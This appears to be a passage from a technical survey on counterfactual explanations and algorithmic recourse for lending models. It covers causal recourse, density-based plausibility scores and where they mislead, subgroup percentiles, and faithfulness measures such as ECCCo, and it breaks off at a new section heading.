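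These methods need a list of candidate graphs that includes the true one, and they assume that no hidden factor influences more than one feature. The list can also grow exponentially with the number of arrows whose direction is unknown. Li and colleagues could count true successes only because they simulated the applicants.

### Keeping the result among real cases

A causal model predicts how an action changes a person's features, but the resulting combination of features may still be very rare. *On Data Manifolds Entailed by Structural Causal Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) combines the causal search with a preference for dense regions of the data.

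They start from the set of all results that an applicant could reach by acting on the chosen features. For the applicant in the income example, different raises trace out a line on a chart of income and spending, which runs from (1, 0.5) through (1.5, 0.75) to (2, 1). If the equations are smooth and each result determines the unobserved factors uniquely, such a set is a manifold in the strict sense, with one dimension for every feature she acts on. The search measures the length of the route along it and stretches each step by

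$$\big(\alpha\, p(x) + \beta\big)^{-1/d}$$

where $p(x)$ is the data density, $d$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much density matters. With two features and a negligible $\beta$, a step counts double where the density is a quarter as high.

Every point on this route is a predicted result for the same applicant, whereas a FACE route passes through other people's records. Density still affects the choice between actions. With $a$ at 0.5, a raise of 1 takes her to a point about a quarter as dense as the one she reaches by cutting her spending by 0.5, so the cut looks better in both size and density.

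Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared their method with Karimi and colleagues' causal search on the Adult census data and on COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, using causal graphs from earlier work. To avoid relying on their own causal model, they also measured routes with a density estimated directly from the data. By this measure, their routes for a linear classifier on Adult were less than half as long as those from Karimi and colleagues' search (between 1.1 and 1.3, against 2.7), while the recommended changes were only 6% larger. On COMPAS, their routes were only about 10% shorter. We should expect shorter routes from a method that minimises route length, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone would find the actions easier.

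The argument is that the data are a snapshot of people who keep changing jobs, incomes and debts, so a combination of features that hardly anyone has may be hard to reach. Rarity is a reasonable hint of difficulty for common changes like a new job. It is a weaker hint for a small group, where a combination may be missing because few people have tried to reach it.

### Approval and repayment

A correct causal model of the features predicts whether an action will get the applicant approved, but not whether she will repay. The three steps correctly predict that installing a landline, as in the earlier example, raises her score, although it makes her no more likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish *acceptance* (being approved) from *improvement* (becoming more likely to repay), and their method recommends actions that improve the true outcome as well as the prediction.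 To tell whether an action brings improvement, a lender has to include repayment in the causal model and work out how the action affects it.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens to the lender's model when many people follow its advice. They use linear equations and a linear score with weights $w$. The action that gives an applicant the best balance of score and effort is

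$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x\, w$$

where $C$ holds the cost of changing each feature, $\kappa$ is larger when people can change more easily, and $G_x$ adds up the effects of each feature on the others along every path in the graph. A second set of numbers, $G_y$, gives the effect of each action on the true outcome.

Suppose the score counts savings and the number of credit cards equally, both are equally easy to change, and neither affects the other. With $\kappa$ at 2, the applicant raises both by 1 and her score goes up by 2. If only savings affect repayment, her true outcome improves by 1, so the model's scores are now too high for her and everyone else who followed the advice. When the bank retrains the model on these people, the number of credit cards gets less weight, and new cards may no longer help the applicants who opened them.

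Avasarala and colleagues therefore look for a *stable* model, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have responded to it. They tested this on simulated loan applicants and on credit-card data from Taiwan. The stable model predicted outcomes better than a model trained without regard to people's responses, and its advantage grew as it became easier for people to change. On the simulated loans, full retraining never settled on one model when $\kappa$ was 5, 10 or 15, although small, gradual updates kept moving towards a stable model. Their proof of convergence covers only values of $\kappa$ below about 0.00000001, so it has little relevance to a real lender.

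They conclude that taking causes into account reduces the incentive to game the model, but their experiments are weak evidence for this. They measured prediction error and how far features moved, not how often people gamed the score. They also estimated the effects on the outcome by regression, which would count a landline as a cause of repayment even if staying at one address explained both. The outcome for the Taiwanese customers was another model's prediction, so we can't tell from this test whether anyone's repayment would improve. Under their printed formula, the simulated loan score falls for most applicants as income and savings rise. This is the reverse of the formula Li and colleagues use for the same kind of simulated applicant, and may be a misprint.

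The argument doesn't depend on these experiments. A lender that recommends only actions that improve repayment risks less when people follow its advice. Finding such actions takes more causal knowledge than predicting approval, because the lender knows exactly how a feature affects its own model's output but has to estimate how the feature affects repayment.

### A guessed graph or none

One objection to using a causal model is that nobody knows the graph. Karimi and colleagues accept this, but reply that the objection applies to every method that recommends actions. A search that lets features change independently also assumes a graph, one with no arrows between the features, and it can lead people to expect a loan that they won't get.

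A guessed graph isn't necessarily better than the empty one, even though the reply is right that every method of giving advice makes causal assumptions. In the income example, a lender that assumes income drives spending will recommend the smallest sufficient change under that graph, a spending cut of 0.5. If spending actually drives income, the cut also lowers her income by 0.2 and leaves her at 0.8, short of the required 1. A lender that makes the opposite mistake will recommend raising her income by 0.5, which leaves her at 0.75. A lender that ignores the dependence would ask for a change of 0.5 in either income or spending, and one of the two would work. Choosing between them at random would succeed half the time, so guessing the direction of the arrow helps only if the guess is right more than half the time.

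Nor does a strong correlation prove the empty graph wrong, since it may come entirely from a shared cause such as a wealthy family.

Causal models are practical because lenders often know part of the graph and rarely need all of it. To predict the effect of a raise, a lender needs to know what depends on income, but not what causes income. Some arrows are beyond dispute, such as the one from age to years of work. Others are known from physics. Karimi and colleagues mention a farming team choosing where to plant rice, where every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about one degree. A counterfactual that recommends higher ground while keeping the temperature fixed may not improve the harvest.

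For the remaining links, a cautious lender can count the side effects that would hurt the applicant and ignore those that would help. The recommended change is then always enough for approval when two features are joined by a single arrow of unknown direction, or only by a shared cause, provided the equations are linear and her circumstances stay the same. In the example, this method gives the spending cut of 0.83, and for salary and savings it gives the same answer as the plain search. The applicant may change more than she needs to, and with many features the required change can become too large to be useful.

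Lenders could replace some of these guesses with evidence, because some refused applicants reapply. A bank that keeps both applications and the advice it gave in between already has the before-and-after records that Plečko and colleagues had to simulate. It would learn most by randomly assigning different advice to similar applicants and following up all of them, including those who never reapply.

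## How plausibility is scored and where density scores mislead

A bank cannot wait years to follow up refused applicants before deciding whether a counterfactual is realistic enough to put in a letter. Researchers who compare methods have to judge thousands of counterfactuals at once. Both usually rely on a score calculated from recorded cases, but two scores can rank the same counterfactuals differently.

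### The scores in use

The most direct score is the *log-density*, $\log \hat p(x' \mid y^+)$, where $\hat p$ is a kernel estimate, a flow or some other estimate of the class's density. Higher is better. The score reflects the target class only if the estimate does. Furman and colleagues fit flows to each class separately in their benchmark, but they assign records to classes by the model's predictions instead of the true labels. As in the rare-class example, this ranks valid counterfactuals in the same order as the overall density $p(x)$, apart from estimation error.

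Other scores use distances and need no density estimate. The simplest is the average distance to the $k$ nearest recorded cases, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(k)}$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x' - x_{(i)} \rVert$$

Lower scores are better. Liedeker and colleagues used the five nearest cases of any class, and *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also uses neighbours regardless of class. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists versions that use only neighbours from the target class and others that count how many neighbours belong to it.

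In symbols, the *local outlier factor* (LOF) is

$$\text{LOF}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x')} \frac{\rho(x_i)}{\rho(x')}$$

$N_k(x')$ is the set of the $k$ nearest recorded cases, and $\rho$ is roughly one divided by the average distance from a case to its own nearest neighbours. Scores well above 1 suggest an outlier. *CONFEX* (2025) reports only +1 for an inlier or −1 for an outlier, so a slight outlier and an extreme one get the same score.

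An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also serve as a score. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover a case from a corrupted copy. Van Looveren and Klaise proposed two scores that bring in the class:

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_{y^+}(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x' - AE_{y}(x')\rVert^2 + \epsilon} \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\lVert AE_{y^+}(x') - AE(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1 + \epsilon}$$

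$AE_{y^+}$ is an autoencoder trained on the target class, $AE_y$ is trained on the factual's class, and $AE$ is trained on all the data. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. IM1 is low when $AE_{y^+}$ reconstructs the counterfactual better than $AE_y$ does. IM2 is low when $AE_{y^+}$ and $AE$ reconstruct it similarly. Training an autoencoder for every class takes a lot of computing, as DFKI points out.

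The *trust score*, the only one that tracked people's ratings in the study by Liedeker and colleagues, is also a ratio:

$$\text{trust}(x') = \frac{d_{\text{other}}(x')}{d_{\text{pred}}(x')}$$

$d_{\text{pred}}$ is the average distance to the nearest few members of the class the model assigns, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the same average for the nearest other class. Because the trust score is the ratio $d_{\text{other}}/d_{\text{pred}}$, it can hide how unrealistic a case is. Suppose one class clusters tightly at 0 and the target class at 4. A borderline counterfactual at 2.5 has a trust score of 2.5/1.5, or 1.67. One at 10, far beyond any real case, also scores 1.67 (10/6).

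Altmeyer's team measures implausibility as the mean distance to a sample $X_{y^+}$ from the target class:

$$\text{impl}(x') = \frac{1}{|X_{y^+}|}\sum_{x \in X_{y^+}} \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

Earlier work used the distance to the nearest member of the class. Altmeyer and colleagues averaged the distance to many members because the nearest one might be an outlier.

| Score | Better when | Uses the target class |
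|---|---|---|
| Log-density | Higher | Only if fitted to that class |
| Distance to nearest cases | Lower | Only if restricted to that class |
| Local outlier factor | Near 1 | Only if restricted to that class |
| Autoencoder error | Lower | Only if trained on that class |
| IM1 and IM2 | Lower | Yes |
| Trust score | Higher | Yes, if the counterfactual is valid |
| Mean distance to the target class | Lower | Yes |

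Maximum mean discrepancy and the Fréchet inception distance compare whole sets of cases, so they can't show which counterfactual in a set is unrealistic.

### Putting the scores to the test

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested whether scores for image counterfactuals give sensible results. They compared the Wachter search, which barely changes an image, with Van Looveren and Klaise's method and their own generative method, which makes larger and more realistic changes.

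Their easiest test used handwritten digits with random new labels. Ten pixels in the top left corner encoded the label, so a good counterfactual had to change only those pixels. The generative method did so, and every realism score ranked it first. On ordinary digits and on photographs of faces, the scores disagreed:

| Images and method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | Fréchet distance | Second classifier agrees |
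|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Wachter search | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50 | 73% |
| Digits, prototype-guided | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308 | 38% |
| Digits, generative | 0.88 | 0.17 | 91 | 93% |
| Faces, Wachter search | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| Faces, prototype-guided | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| Faces, generative | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

Lower is better in every column but the last. On digits, the Wachter search had the best Fréchet distance, probably because an almost unchanged digit still has the summary statistics of a real one. On faces, IM1 and IM2 scores were nearly the same for all methods, and both were slightly better for the least realistic images.

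The last column is the *oracle score*, which Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed themselves. It is the share of counterfactuals to which a second, separately trained classifier gives the same class as the model. The score is meant to expose tiny adversarial changes, which usually change the prediction of only the model they were made for. The generative method scored highest on both datasets, but the second classifier also gave the same class as the model to 83% of the Wachter search's faces, so a high oracle score doesn't prove that the images are realistic.

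Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescored the same digits after changing the pixel range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and retraining the scoring networks to match. The generative method's IM2 rose from 0.17 to 1.47. Someone who compared that figure with the prototype-guided method's 0.53 on the old scale would have wrongly preferred the prototype-guided method. Two published papers used these two ranges, and their IM2 values differ by a factor of about ten. The oracle score for the Wachter search also changed, falling from 73% to 48%, although the images were the same.

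Individual scores can be stranger than the averages. IM2 was better for an almost black image than for a recognisable 8, presumably because a black image contains little to reconstruct. IM1 was twice as good for a 1 turned into a 7 as for a 1 turned into an equally convincing 0, possibly because a 0 has more white pixels to reconstruct.

Hvilshøj and colleagues judged by eye which images were realistic, and they rated those from their own method the most realistic. A panel of independent judges would have made the rankings more convincing. The findings about the black image and the effect of rescaling don't need independent judges.

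They recommend reporting several scores together, such as the Fréchet distance for realism and the oracle score to catch adversarial changes. For images with several labels, they propose training one classifier per label and checking that unrelated labels don't change. For example, adding makeup to a face shouldn't change whether it is smiling. Combinations like these work because the scores fail in different ways. By contrast, log-density, LOF and distance to neighbours all measure whether there are real cases nearby, so doing well on all three shows little more than doing well on one.

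A score can also be so easy to do well on that it doesn't separate methods. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) found in *ElliCE* that LOF values were close to 1 for every method and dataset they tested, and concluded that the counterfactuals lie on the data manifold. That may be right, but a counterfactual that stayed in a dense part of the factual's class would also have an LOF near 1.

### When the method has already seen the test

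A method that optimises a score will usually do well on it. PPCEF evaluates its method with the same flow that the method optimises, and DANCE uses its own penalty. Sabu and colleagues train PAR to maximise likelihood under a model of the accepted class, then report likelihood under the same model as plausibility.

The same thing happens with outlier scores. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) discards every candidate that LOF marks as an outlier, then measures plausibility as $\exp(1 - \text{LOF})$, capped at 1. On the German credit data, ACE averages 0.94 and its rival BayCon averages 0.23, which corresponds to an LOF of roughly 2.5. The comparison shows that ACE's filter works, but not whether its counterfactuals are more realistic by any other standard.

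Searching for a high density estimate tends to find places where the estimate is too high. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally realistic and the errors in their estimated log-densities are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log-density of the highest-scoring candidate will be overestimated by about 3.2 on average, which is a factor of about 25 in density. Rescoring that candidate with the same density model repeats the error. A different kind of model, fitted to records not used in the search, is much less likely to make the same error.

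### The empty middle

Altmeyer's mean distance has a flaw when a class has more than one cluster. Suppose half of the target class clusters around −1 and half around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A counterfactual at 0, in the empty gap between the clusters, is on average 1.00 from the members of the class. A counterfactual at +1, the center of a cluster, is on average 0.16 from the members of that cluster and 2.00 from the rest, for an overall average of 1.08. The counterfactual in the gap therefore scores better, although the density at +1 is about 134,000 times as high.

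Good borrowers could easily form clusters like these, such as young renters with no debts and older owners with large mortgages. An applicant halfway between the two groups, with a half-sized mortgage and a half-owned house, would then look more typical than members of either group.

Distance to the nearest cases doesn't have this problem. With 100 recorded members of the class, the nearest member is typically about 0.5 from the gap's centre but only about 0.005 from the cluster's centre. Averaging the distances to the nearest five or ten members of the target class keeps this advantage and still protects against a single stray neighbour.

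### Pounds or logarithms

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes with the units used to measure the features. Furman and colleagues report a log-density of 8.50 in one experiment, which is a density of about 4,900. The density can be this high because their features run from 0 to 1 and the cases are concentrated in a small part of that range. With ten features, measuring each from 0 to 10 instead would lower every log-density by 23. This doesn't matter within one dataset, because every case shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

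Taking logarithms does change the ranking by density. Suppose incomes have a median of £30,000 and their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The density of incomes in pounds peaks at about £11,000, where it is 1.65 times as high as at £30,000. The density of their logarithms peaks at £30,000, where it is 1.65 times as high as at £11,000. The ranking reverses, even though the people are the same, because logarithms spread out the low incomes that are crowded together in pounds.

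A threshold on density has the same problem. If the bank accepts the densest region that contains 95% of people, it accepts incomes from about £800 to £156,000 when it measures income in pounds, and from about £4,200 to £213,000 when it uses the logarithm of income. It would therefore reject an income of £180,000 as implausible on the pound scale but accept it on the logarithmic scale.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is general and that no improvement in the estimate removes it. If $z = f(x)$ is another way of writing down the same case, then

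$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

A normalising flow makes the same correction for stretching. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable $f$ can give each point any chosen density, including the same density everywhere. With a single feature such as income, the bank can easily do this by replacing each value with its percentile. All incomes then have the same density, so no density threshold can separate them.

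The ratio of $p(x' \mid y^+)$ to $p(x')$ is the same whether a feature is expressed in pounds or as a logarithm, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor. But by Bayes' rule, this ratio measures only how strongly the features indicate the target class, and a case unlike any real person can indicate it very strongly.

Distances to neighbours also depend on units, so using them instead of density doesn't solve the problem. The bank has to choose a scale on which equal differences mean about the same thing. For income, that is probably a logarithmic scale, since an extra £1,000 makes more difference to someone on £10,000 than to someone on £200,000. If a counterfactual looks plausible on one scale but not on another, its density score doesn't establish whether it is realistic.

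### Why the densest case can be an odd one

With many features, the densest point can be far from every real case. If 100 independent features each follow a standard bell curve, density is highest at the centre, where every feature is exactly average. Yet almost every case lies at a distance of about 10 from the centre, because each feature adds an average of 1 to the squared distance. The centre is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as dense as a point at distance 10, but the region around it is so small that it contains almost no cases.

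*Typicality tests* allow for this by comparing a case's log-density with the average for real cases. Le Lan and Dinh give the general definition, which for a single case becomes

$$\big|\log p(x') + H\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or minus the average log-density. In the example, the centre's log-density is 50 above the average, and the standard deviation among real cases is 7.1. The centre is therefore about seven standard deviations too dense, and the test rejects it.

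With $d$ such features, the centre is $\sqrt{d/2}$ standard deviations above the average. That is 1 for two features, 2.2 for ten and 3.4 for the 23 in HELOC, so the problem appears even in an ordinary lending dataset. It affects PAR, which looks for the most likely approved case, more than a search that stops once it reaches a threshold.

A case can pass a typicality test and still be unrealistic. Someone who is average on 99 features and ten standard deviations from the average on the last one is at a distance of 10, just as typical cases are, so their log-density is almost exactly typical. The test also depends on units as much as density does. If the scale gives every case the same density, as percentiles do, every case passes.

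### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

Deep generative models sometimes assign higher densities, or likelihoods, to unfamiliar data than to the data they were trained on. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) describes the best-known example, which Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2019. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. In a later test with the flow model Glow, the familiar photograph had the higher likelihood in only 6.4% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph.

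There are several explanations for why density scores mislead. Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to typical sets, while others blamed errors in the fitted model. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also describes this dispute. Another group found that simple images, which compress well, tend to get high likelihoods. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the directions in which the data vary least can dominate the likelihood.

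Suppose an image has 50 directions of fine texture and one direction that captures what it shows, each following a standard bell curve. A typical image has a log-density 25.5 below the peak, and nearly all of that gap comes from texture. A perfectly smooth image that is five standard deviations off in what it shows is only 12.5 below the peak, so its density is more than 400,000 times that of a typical image. A blurred counterfactual from a variational autoencoder can therefore score higher on density than a sharp photograph.

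For images, *The Signal in the Noise* and Kim's *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) both still treat likelihood as an unreliable guide to unfamiliar data. Kim distorts images more strongly the less they resemble a stored set of familiar ones, which restores the expected order on standard tests, with familiar images receiving higher likelihoods. Other methods compare the likelihoods from two models, correct for an image's complexity, or train several models and penalise disagreement. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that all such corrections still reduce a model to one or a few numbers, and that classical tests of fit can lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

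Tabular data is much less affected. Kim and colleagues tested a flow's likelihood as an anomaly detector on 47 tabular datasets, against 13 other detectors. On average, the flow gave the normal case a higher likelihood than the anomaly in 86% of pairs, while the best of the other detectors ranked 84% of pairs correctly. They attribute the difference from images to weaker links between features and to fewer dimensions, since most of these datasets have under 100 and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. They mention genomic data as an exception.

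Their claim that real failures are rare depends partly on how they define failure. They count a failure only if most other detectors beat the flow, each by a substantial margin. On a yeast dataset, the flow did worse than chance, but this didn't count because only seven detectors beat it, one of them by just 0.0002. The 86% is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that definition.

So a lender can reasonably use a flow to score ordinary tabular counterfactuals. But the 86% figure may not carry over to counterfactuals from a density-guided search that uses the same flow, because the search designs them to get high likelihoods and nobody did that with the anomalies in those datasets.

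### Rare people who exist

Even if a lender had a perfect density estimate on a sensible scale, the estimate would give low scores to real people who are unusual.

Suppose 95% of good borrowers are employees and 5% are self-employed. On some financial measure, employees average 0 and the self-employed average 6, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the lender sets the density threshold so that 95% of all good borrowers exceed it, the threshold rejects 1.4% of employees and 73% of the self-employed as implausible. The median threshold that Artelt and Hammer used would reject 47% of employees and all of the self-employed.

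A self-employed applicant who asks for a counterfactual may then be told that none exists, or get one that turns her into an employee. The average plausibility score will not show this, because it improves if a method moves everyone towards the larger group. People at the edge of a group can also get poor counterfactuals, even without a threshold. Furman and colleagues report that methods which recommend one change for a whole group push its outlying members into regions of lower density.

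One reply is to report ranks instead of densities. The *class percentile* of a counterfactual is the share of real members of the target class that are no denser than it is:

$$r(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat p(x_i \mid y^+) \le \hat p(x' \mid y^+)\big]$$

The $n$ cases should be held out when fitting the density estimate, because many estimates are too high at the points used to fit them. A percentile is easier to read than a log-density of 8.50, and multiplying every feature by a constant doesn't change it. It can also serve as a typicality test if the lender treats a percentile near 100 as a warning when there are many features.

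The class percentile doesn't help the self-employed by itself. A *subgroup percentile*, which compares the applicant only with good borrowers from her own group, does:

| Score | Most typical employee | Most typical self-employed borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.379 | 0.020 |
| Mean distance to the target class | 1.06 | 5.74 |
| Class percentile | 100 | 6 |
| Subgroup percentile | 100 | 100 |

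The local outlier factor would also be about 1 for both, since it compares each person with their neighbours. This works only if the small group has clearly more members than the number of neighbours $k$. Otherwise the neighbours include employees, and the self-employed borrower looks like an outlier again.

Subgroup percentiles are unreliable when the group is small. With 30 recorded borrowers, an estimated percentile of 5 has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish an unusual case from an impossible one. The lender also has to decide which groups to use, and some applicants will be rare in all of them. For these applicants, a low score is a reason to have a person review the case instead of letting the software reject it.

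People whom the lender turned away are missing from the records of good borrowers, and using percentiles doesn't correct for this. If the bank never lent to the self-employed, the records contain no self-employed borrowers to compare with, and adding more records of the same kind won't help.

### A snapshot of people who move

Density describes who exists at one moment. It contains no information about who can become whom, even if nobody is missing from the records.

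Suppose that in each of two towns, half the people have low savings and half have high savings. Nobody in the first town ever changes groups, while half of each group in the second town switches every year. A survey would find the same distribution in both towns, so high savings would have the same density, LOF and percentile. But for someone with low savings, the chance of reaching high savings by next year is zero in the first town and one half in the second.

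*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* links the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest recorded cases with "feasibility with respect to the data". This distance doesn't depend on the applicant's starting point, so a given counterfactual gets the same value for every applicant. A counterfactual 24-year-old with eight years of work is equally close to real borrowers whether the applicant is a 23-year-old with seven years of work or an 18-year-old with none.

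A snapshot of the data can also make a possible change look impossible. When a new kind of job or loan appears, hardly anyone has it yet, so a counterfactual that includes it will have a low density until the data include more people who have it.

### An order for the checks

Researchers who compare methods should publish the spread of percentiles for each group, including the worst cases, because an average can hide a group for which the method fails. A lender that wants to check one counterfactual can start with the tests that are cheap and hard to argue with:

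1. Round every feature to a value it can take, run the model again, and apply the fixed rules, such as years of work never rising by more than age. Rounding can undo validity, and no density score is as reliable as a rule.
2. Find the class percentile, using held-out records and a density estimate that the search did not use. Be suspicious of very low values and, with many features, of very high ones.
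3. If the percentile is low, find it again within the applicant's own group before rejecting anything.
4. Repeat the calculation on another reasonable scale, such as logarithms for money.
5. Pull out the five nearest real members of the target class and see which features still differ. This catches empty gaps, and a loan officer can do it without knowing what a density is.
6. Ask whether someone who starts where the applicant is now could get there, and how long it would take. The answer has to come from a causal model, from before-and-after records or from someone who knows the applicant's line of work.

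## Whether a plausible counterfactual still explains the model and survives retraining

A counterfactual can pass all six checks and still reveal little about the model that refused the applicant. Artelt and Hammer prove an extreme version of this. If the classes don't overlap and a model makes no errors, the nearest counterfactual above a given density threshold is the same for every such model. As mentioned earlier, the requirement $f(x') = y^+$ is redundant for an error-free model. Such a model can exist only if no case could belong to two classes, so any case with $p(x', y^+) > 0$ has zero density in every other class, and the model must assign it to the target class. The search therefore reduces to

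$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(x', y^+) \ge \delta$$

The model $f$ no longer appears. (An error rate of zero still allows mistakes on isolated cases of probability zero, which the proof ignores.)

Real classes usually overlap, so Artelt and Hammer also give a local version. It requires the model to classify the applicant correctly and to assign the target class to the nearest other case that meets the density threshold. All models that meet both requirements give the applicant the same counterfactual, even if they disagree about almost everyone else.

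Their experiments fit the theory. On Iris, the median distance of the density-constrained counterfactuals was 4.06 for both softmax regression and a decision tree, whereas the plain search gave 1.80 and 1.19. Equal medians don't prove that the counterfactuals were the same, but on handwritten digits, where the medians were 110.10 and 114.78, the images for the two models also looked nearly identical. The model still mattered on other datasets, such as breast cancer, where the constrained distances were 81.47 for softmax regression and 22.27 for the tree.

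### What a model-free counterfactual hides

Suppose everyone who repaid a loan earns at least £40,000 and lives in the north of a city, while everyone who defaulted earns less than £30,000 and lives in the south. Bank A's model approves anyone who earns more than £35,000, and Bank B's model approves anyone who lives in the north. Both models classify all of these borrowers correctly.

An applicant who earns £25,000 and lives in the south applies to both banks, and both refuse her. At each bank, the nearest plausible counterfactual is that she earns £40,000 and lives in the north. The plain search gives a different answer for each bank. At Bank A she needs to earn just over £35,000, and at Bank B she needs to move to the north. Neither answer describes an applicant like those in the records, but together they show that Bank B decides by address.

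The impossible teenager was a weak basis for an explanation because nobody like that will ever apply. The records contain no northerner on £25,000 either, but one could apply next week, and Bank B would lend to her.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a 2026 paper on describing a language model's internal states in words, repeats a principle from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues. If a method's output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, the method explains nothing about the model. A density-constrained search does somewhat better, because a randomised model would reject many of its counterfactuals. A generator that learns only from recorded outcomes, as CRUDS does, fails this test until someone checks validity. Even then, we learn only that the model agrees with the data about one case.

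A realistic counterfactual can still change the model's prediction for a bad reason. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that most image methods use a generative model to stay on the data manifold, but don't protect against small irregularities in the classifier on the manifold itself. A search can exploit one of these irregularities and return a convincing image whose new label depends on it.

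### Matching what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a handwritten 9 and a simple network that classifies over 90% of digits correctly. They used three methods to turn the image into a 7. The Wachter search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9, the method of Schut and colleagues returned one that looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a fairly convincing 7. The network classified all three as a 7 with high confidence, so its predictions give no reason to prefer any of them as an explanation.

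They therefore propose a separate standard. A counterfactual is *faithful* if

$$x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is their definition of plausibility with the true distribution of the target class replaced by the distribution the model has learned.

An ordinary classifier doesn't report such a distribution, but one can be read from its *logits*, the raw scores for each class that it converts into probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues define the *energy* of a case, $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, as minus its logit for the target class, and treat low energy as high density:

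$$p_\theta(x \mid y^+) \propto \exp\big(-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y^+)\big)$$

To sample the class as the model has learned it, the method starts from random points and repeatedly takes small, slightly noisy steps towards lower energy. A counterfactual's *unfaithfulness* is its average distance from the points where this process ends, just as its implausibility score is its average distance from real members of the class.

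Their method, ECCCo (short for energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals), searches for

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(f(x'), y^+\big) + \lambda_1 d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual penalties for missing the target class and for distance from the original input. The energy term pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical under the model.

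The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty using *conformal prediction*. This method first scores how badly the true label fits the model's prediction for each case in a held-out set. For an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is set so that 90% of these scores fall at or below it. A new case then gets the set of all labels whose scores are within the cut-off. A clear case typically gets one label, while a borderline case may get both "approve" and "refuse". The penalty grows with the size of the set, so it pushes the counterfactual away from borderline cases.

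### Repairing the explanation or the model

The most informative test used California Housing, a dataset of house prices. Altmeyer and colleagues explained an ordinary ensemble of neural networks and an ensemble with *energy-based training*. This kind of training teaches a network to classify and also to give real cases lower energy than the samples it generates itself. Lower is better throughout:

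| Method | Implausibility, ordinary ensemble | Unfaithfulness, ordinary ensemble | Implausibility, energy-trained | Unfaithfulness, energy-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally realistic for the ordinary and energy-trained ensembles, because their realism comes from a separate autoencoder. Someone who saw only those counterfactuals would not learn that the ordinary ensemble modelled the data much less accurately. ECCCo's counterfactuals showed the difference. For the ordinary ensemble, they were less realistic than those from the plain search, but for the energy-trained ensemble, they were nearly as realistic as REVISE's.

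Changing the model also had a much larger effect than changing the method. For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo was only 9% less unfaithful than the plain search. Energy-based training cut the unfaithfulness of every method by more than half, and afterwards REVISE and ECCCo were about equally faithful. A better search can make one explanation look realistic, but it doesn't stop the model from treating unrealistic cases as typical of the class.

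Altmeyer and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible ones. Their implausibility and unfaithfulness scores both use average distance, which can favour a point in an empty gap between clusters, and the unfaithfulness score measures something close to what ECCCo optimises. On handwritten digits, a simple network's unfaithfulness scores ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248 across all methods. Removing the conformal penalty, which they describe as important, changed unfaithfulness by just 0.01 for either ensemble on California Housing.

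A deeper problem with the definition is that two networks can make identical decisions and have different faithful counterfactuals. If a network adds the same quantity to the logits of every class, its predictions stay the same, because the quantity cancels when the logits become probabilities, but all its energies change.

If the logits of Bank B's network depend only on address, the network represents a good borrower as a northerner with any income, and the nearest faithful counterfactual correctly changes only the address. With energy-based training, the network would also learn that northerners in the records earn more. A faithful counterfactual would then raise the applicant's income too, even if the network still classified applicants by address alone. Faithfulness in this sense measures what the network has learned about the class, which may include facts it doesn't use to classify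 applicants.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

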